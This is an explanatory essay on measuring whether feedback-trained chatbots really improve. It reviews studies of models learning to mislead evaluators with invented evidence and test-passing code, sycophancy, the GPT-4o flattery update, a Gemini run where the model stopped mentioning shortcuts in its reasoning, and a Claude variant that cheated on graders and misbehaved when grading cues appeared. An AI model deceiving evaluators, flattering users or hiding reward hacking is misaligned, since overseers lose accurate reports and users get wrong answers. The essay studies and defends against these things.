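People who use chatbots for work often rely on informal trials, which they call vibe-testing. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all with technical backgrounds, and analysed 40 public comparisons of models. Of the volunteers, 82% had tested models this way and 86% had used a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. They mostly tried tasks from their own work and compared answers side by side. Besides correctness, 59% judged clarity and 41% judged how well an answer fitted their way of working.

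The researchers then imitated this with AI judges. They rewrote programming problems to suit four kinds of user and told the judges what each kind would value. In a comparison of GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, one model's win rate for a beginner rose from 3% with the original problems to 77% with the personalised ones. Its win rate was 6% when the problems were reworded without being personalised, so rewording alone doesn't explain the increase.

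No real beginners judged these answers, and GPT-5.1 was one of the judges in a comparison that included its own answers. Still, the reversal was large enough to be a good reason to choose test prompts carefully. A developer could ask a few dozen users to bring tasks from their own work and say what they want from an answer before they see one. Blind comparisons on those tasks would keep the advantages of informal testing and give results that others can check.

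### How existing comparisons measure up

The main experiments that compare feedback designs each meet some of these conditions and miss others.

| Experiment | What the designs had in common | How the researchers judged the trained models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheurer and colleagues: demonstrations, criticism and comparisons | The same Reddit posts and the same number of labels | Human comparisons | Unequal annotation time |
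| Bansal and colleagues: ratings and comparisons | The same language model | Human and AI judges, using both forms | AI labels in training, and comparisons cost four times as much |
| Wang and colleagues at Nvidia: ratings and comparisons | The same answers and annotators | Benchmarks and AI judges | No human judges, and annotators rated answers before comparing them |
| Wu and colleagues: marked faults and comparisons | About the same annotation time | Human judges, on errors and overall preference | Only 200 test questions |
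| Raghavendra and colleagues: demonstrations and comparisons | The same starting models and number of examples | Benchmarks and win rates | Unequal costs, and data from different collections |

Wu and colleagues' experiment comes closest, but it was too small. Marking faults won 61 comparisons and lost 49. Counting each tie as half a win, the win rate was 53%, with an interval of about 48% to 58% even if all the judgements were independent. If the true ratio of wins to losses is 61 to 49, a test would need about 880 judgements with a winner, by Lee's formula. At the same rate of ties, that would take about 1,600 questions, eight times as many as the researchers used.

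*JudgmentBench* (2026) has better statistics but tests only the judgements, not a model trained on them. It used answers constructed to differ in quality, and annotators recovered the intended order much better by comparing answers (correlation 0.91) than by scoring them with rubrics (0.15). Comparisons were also quicker, with a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7. The intervals account for repeated judgements by the same person, and removing any one annotator hardly changed the result. However, annotators chose the better answer in only 66.9% of comparisons, and about two-thirds of that advantage over chance was associated with length. A model trained on those comparisons might therefore learn mainly to write longer answers.

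Outsiders can't easily run better tests on the data that companies use. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. A company that already buys labels in batches can run a test more easily, by randomly assigning annotators to two designs for one batch. At Lambert's prices of $1 to $10 per comparison, 2,000 final judgements would cost between $2,000 and $20,000, a small addition to a $500,000 contract. The repeated training runs could cost far more than the judgements if the model is large.

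## Finding out when approval rises but answers do not improve

Even a well-designed comparison of two models can favour the wrong one if its judges miss the same errors as the annotators who supplied the training data. Training doesn't penalise those errors, and may encourage them if they make answers more appealing. The share of answers that people approve depends on three numbers:

approval = c × a + (1 - c) × w

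Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, and people approve 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is 66%. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that people approve 60% of them, overall approval rises to 78% although the model is no more accurate.

A developer who sees only approval can't distinguish this from real progress. If training had instead raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 80%, and people had stayed as hard to fool as before, approval would also have risen from 66% to 78%. Adding more judges of the same kind won't help. High agreement won't help either, since Hosking and colleagues found that annotators can agree well while missing most of the errors in confident answers. The developer needs another source to learn which answers are correct. For a computer program, this could be a thorough set of tests. For a medicine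 dose, it could be a pharmacist with time to look it up, and for instructions on boiling an egg, it could be a check of the yolk after following them.

### An experiment with known answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared approval with correctness on two kinds of task. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had established the right answer. In the programming task, a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, and problems had an average of 34 tests.

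The researchers fine-tuned small models on demonstrations, then applied reinforcement learning. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on votes from Chatbot Arena. They didn't have enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated their evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot. The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, compared with 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

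Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, then judged the models' arguments. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students who knew the programming language judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

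| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning. Without this restriction, the comparison could mislead, because a model that learns to avoid obvious mistakes is left with subtler ones. People would then accept a larger share of its wrong answers even if it had become no more persuasive.

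Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors on the later model's answers, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the result. Lower effort can't explain it either. Evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer on the later model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The later models' wrong answers had fewer of the faults that people look for. Before reinforcement learning, an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, arguments were more consistent and included invented evidence that looked relevant. Programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own. In one case, the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but its clear layout helped evaluators find the mistake. The later model's program passed 26.8% of the full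 set, but it passed every test the evaluators wrote.

The researchers also trained models with rewards only for giving the right answer or passing all the tests. Correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

### Objections to the experiment

Part of the experiment was less realistic than it appeared, because the software cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens during reinforcement learning. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found this in the code and reported it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* GPT-4o classified between 86% and 88% of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened text. The reward models were not given the passage at all, so they could reward a plausible argument but not check it. With Arena votes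 as the reward, the original reading model was right about 52% of the time before reinforcement learning and 50% after, which is no better than guessing between two options. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training, their model gave the same letter in about 98% of its answers.

They then reran the version based on Arena votes, this time using full passages, a newer Llama model that could read them, and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but reintroduced the missing text problem, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain depended on the passages. They report that reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward) disappeared even in the run with missing text, but they define it as accuracy falling while the reward rises. That definition excludes cases where the reward rises and accuracy stays flat, which would also mislead a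 developer.

Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They said that popular training software often cuts long inputs short, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They also said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. The argument about cutting inputs is weak, since a careful developer wouldn't train a model mostly on questions it can't answer. The argument about time is fair for much real annotation, but the original paper should have explained the choice, because it presented the training as standard practice.

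The programming result is better supported. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit of 384 tokens on each program may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the reward in that experiment came from two easy tests, not people's judgements.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human study. The original evaluators accepted more wrong answers after training, regardless of why the models wrote them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that approval can rise without answers becoming more correct when the reward can't detect errors, but weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training. The critics accept that optimising for approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on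 users' feedback.

### When people prefer agreement

A model can also win approval by agreeing with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When the user asked whether it was sure, Claude 1.3, the assistant most easily swayed by a challenge, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

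To find out whether human feedback encouraged models to agree with users, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model used these features to predict which answer the annotator had chosen, and was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs. Annotators favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, and this feature was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. Annotators also favoured truthful answers.

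These two qualities conflict when the user is wrong. The team collected 266 misconceptions and wrote or generated three kinds of reply to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

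Crowd workers also tended to prefer corrections that included an explanation, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had no internet access, and hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves. The answers that agreed with the misconceptions were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had used a reward model to select each one from 4,096 attempts. The experiment shows how annotators may respond to such persuasive answers, but doesn't measure how often they encounter them.

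Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of n responses made an assistant less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated mistakes about poems more often and more often slanted its feedback towards the user's tastes. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training stages probably contributed.

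### Newer evidence on the causes

Whether optimisation increases sycophancy depends on which answers the reward model scores higher. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general rule for this. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with a user's false belief scores Δ more than every answer that corrects it. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty then changes the odds of agreement as follows:

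odds after training = odds before training × exp(βΔ)

β measures how strongly training pushes for a higher reward. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25, and Δ is 1. Agreement rises to 40% when β is 1 and to 65% when β is 2. If corrections score 1 point higher instead, agreement falls to 8% and 3%. The starting point matters too. A model that agrees only 0.1% of the time before training will still do so less than 1% of the time when Δ is 1 and β is 2.

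To test whether real reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each of many prompts containing a user's mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. This could help explain the mixed results for Claude 2, because the overall effect depends on which prompts are in the test.

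The researchers propose penalizing answers that agree with false beliefs. In the example where agreement rises from 20%, a penalty of 1 would keep it at 20%. This prevents training from increasing sycophancy but doesn't remove what was already there, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement. They didn't test their version of the penalty in training. They also conjecture that people who judge answers to their own prompts will produce more sycophantic reward models, because these people are more likely to share the misconception in the prompt.

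Human comparisons aren't the only cause of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from pretrained ones to finished assistants. Earlier studies had disagreed about which stage causes sycophancy, partly because they counted only how often a model changed its answer. That count depends on both how strongly the model favoured its original answer and how far the user shifted it. Suppose the correct answer leads by 3 log-odds in one model and by 1 in another, and a user's claim reduces both leads by 2. Only the second model changes its answer, even though the claim shifted both equally.

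With this measure, a claim in the prompt already influenced every pretrained model, and a professor's claim had more influence than an unreliable person's. But pretrained models mostly kept their answers when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version with further training dropped correct answers more often than the pretrained model it came from. Some of these versions had received only supervised fine-tuning, so training on comparisons can't be the whole explanation. The models were fairly small (7 or 8 billion parameters) and answered only multiple-choice questions.

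A developer who measures one form of sycophancy may miss another. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed forms across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the form 57.8% of the time, but the forms were perfectly distinguishable in the model's internal activity. Similar answers may have different causes and need different remedies. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, report that researchers haven't tested whether people perceive such answers as sycophantic.

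It is hard to tell how much the leading models have improved. Google described Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 and reported that it compared favourably with earlier models. But Zvi complains in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google chose different older models for different measures so that Argon always came out ahead, most clearly on sycophancy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The model was used in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

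In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gives more detail. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

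Changing the weights on two rewards can reverse which answer training favors, even if the rewards themselves stay the same. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer leads by 0.4, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. OpenAI didn't publish its actual weights. It also combined several changes, so we can't tell from the episode how much of the problem came from the thumbs data.

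Before release, the model generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. A small number of users also tried the new version in a trial and seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

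The user trial provided little independent evidence. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the company had just trained the model partly on thumbs ratings. A model that had learned to please users would do well in such a trial whether or not its answers had improved. OpenAI weighed the good trial results against the testers' vague unease and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

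OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and consider blocking a release over behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability. It committed to blocking releases based on expert judgement even when user trials look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline tests and user trials, and consider an early testing phase for volunteers. A sycophancy test would probably have caught this fault. Expert judgement matters more for faults that nobody has written a test for, but it can only prevent them if the company acts on it when a release is due.

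### When feedback changes what a model admits

Automated feedback can hide a problem in a similar way. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, which it produces before answering. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa use the case to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

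According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number it did not mention roughly quadrupled.

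A developer who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. Google also examined the solutions, which showed that it wasn't. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the fall. This was one small run that didn't produce a released model, so the percentages may not carry over to other training. But annotators who mark down admissions of uncertainty or error could create the same incentive, since a model can avoid the penalty by omitting them.

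### Tasks with known answers

The most direct check is to take answers with known errors from the models before and after training, mix them into the evaluators' ordinary work, and see whether the evaluators accept more of the later model's errors. They must not know which tasks are part of the check, or they will take more care than usual.

Such a test needs many wrong answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 30% to 40%, a developer needs about 350 independent judgements of each model's wrong answers. If a model is wrong a fifth of the time, collecting these takes about 1,750 tasks.

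Known answers exist mainly in areas such as mathematics, programming and factual recall. They can't show whether advice about a family quarrel was wise. They may also be incomplete, and a program can pass the available tests but fail in use. Once a developer trains on the known answers, the model can learn to exploit their gaps, so the test tasks have to stay out of training.

### Expert audits

When there is no reference solution to check answers against, a developer can ask experts to check a random sample, with time to look things up and without seeing the original annotators' verdicts. The sample should include answers the annotators approved, since errors they missed won't be found by reviewing only the answers they complained about. If pharmacists check 200 approved answers about medicines and find serious errors in 24, the estimated rate of serious errors among approved answers is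 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7.5% to 16.5%.

Informal spot checks are much weaker. If an expert reads 60 answers and finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 5%. Wen and colleagues point out that persuasive errors can fool developers too, because they are also human. Experts may disagree about open questions, as the AI safety researchers who judged research proposals did. They may also notice a fault but be unable to name it, as happened with GPT-4o. Before the audit, the developer should decide how serious an objection must be to delay a release and who has the final say.

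### What happens to users later

Some errors show up only when a user acts on an answer. A developer could ask a random sample of users a day later whether the program the chatbot wrote still ran, or whether the egg they cooked using its instructions had a runny yolk. It could also ask after a month whether users regretted a decision they had discussed with the chatbot. Randomly assigning users to the old and new models would help separate the model's effect from differences between the people using them. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would revise its feedback to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

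Long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval. If a chatbot reassures someone about a false belief, they may stay satisfied for years, and people who were badly let down may stop using the product and never answer the survey. Asking users a concrete question about what happened is therefore better than asking whether they liked the answer. However, many outcomes also depend on things the model didn't control, and the results may arrive after the developer has released another version.

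### Behaviour that the feedback never covered

A model can learn habits that raters were not judging, so developers also need to test behaviour that the feedback did not cover. To test for sycophancy, they can ask each factual question in several versions that differ only in what the user believes. Suppose a model gets 80% right when the user gives no opinion, 90% when the user suggests the correct answer and 60% when the user suggests a wrong one. The wrong suggestion lowers accuracy by 20 points compared with giving no opinion. Developers should separately test how the model responds when challenged after it has answered, because Yao and colleagues found that giving in to an objection had a different origin from accepting a claim in the prompt.

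Some of the challenges should be correct. Otherwise, a model that never changes its answer would score perfectly, even though it would be useless to someone who had spotted a mistake.

Tests can also miss a habit that appears only in certain settings. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the most faulty automatically graded tasks they could find. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks. On safety tests that didn't involve grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, they could get it to do things it had otherwise refused. A developer who ran only the ordinary tests would have missed this, so it is worth repeating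 them with the cues present in training.
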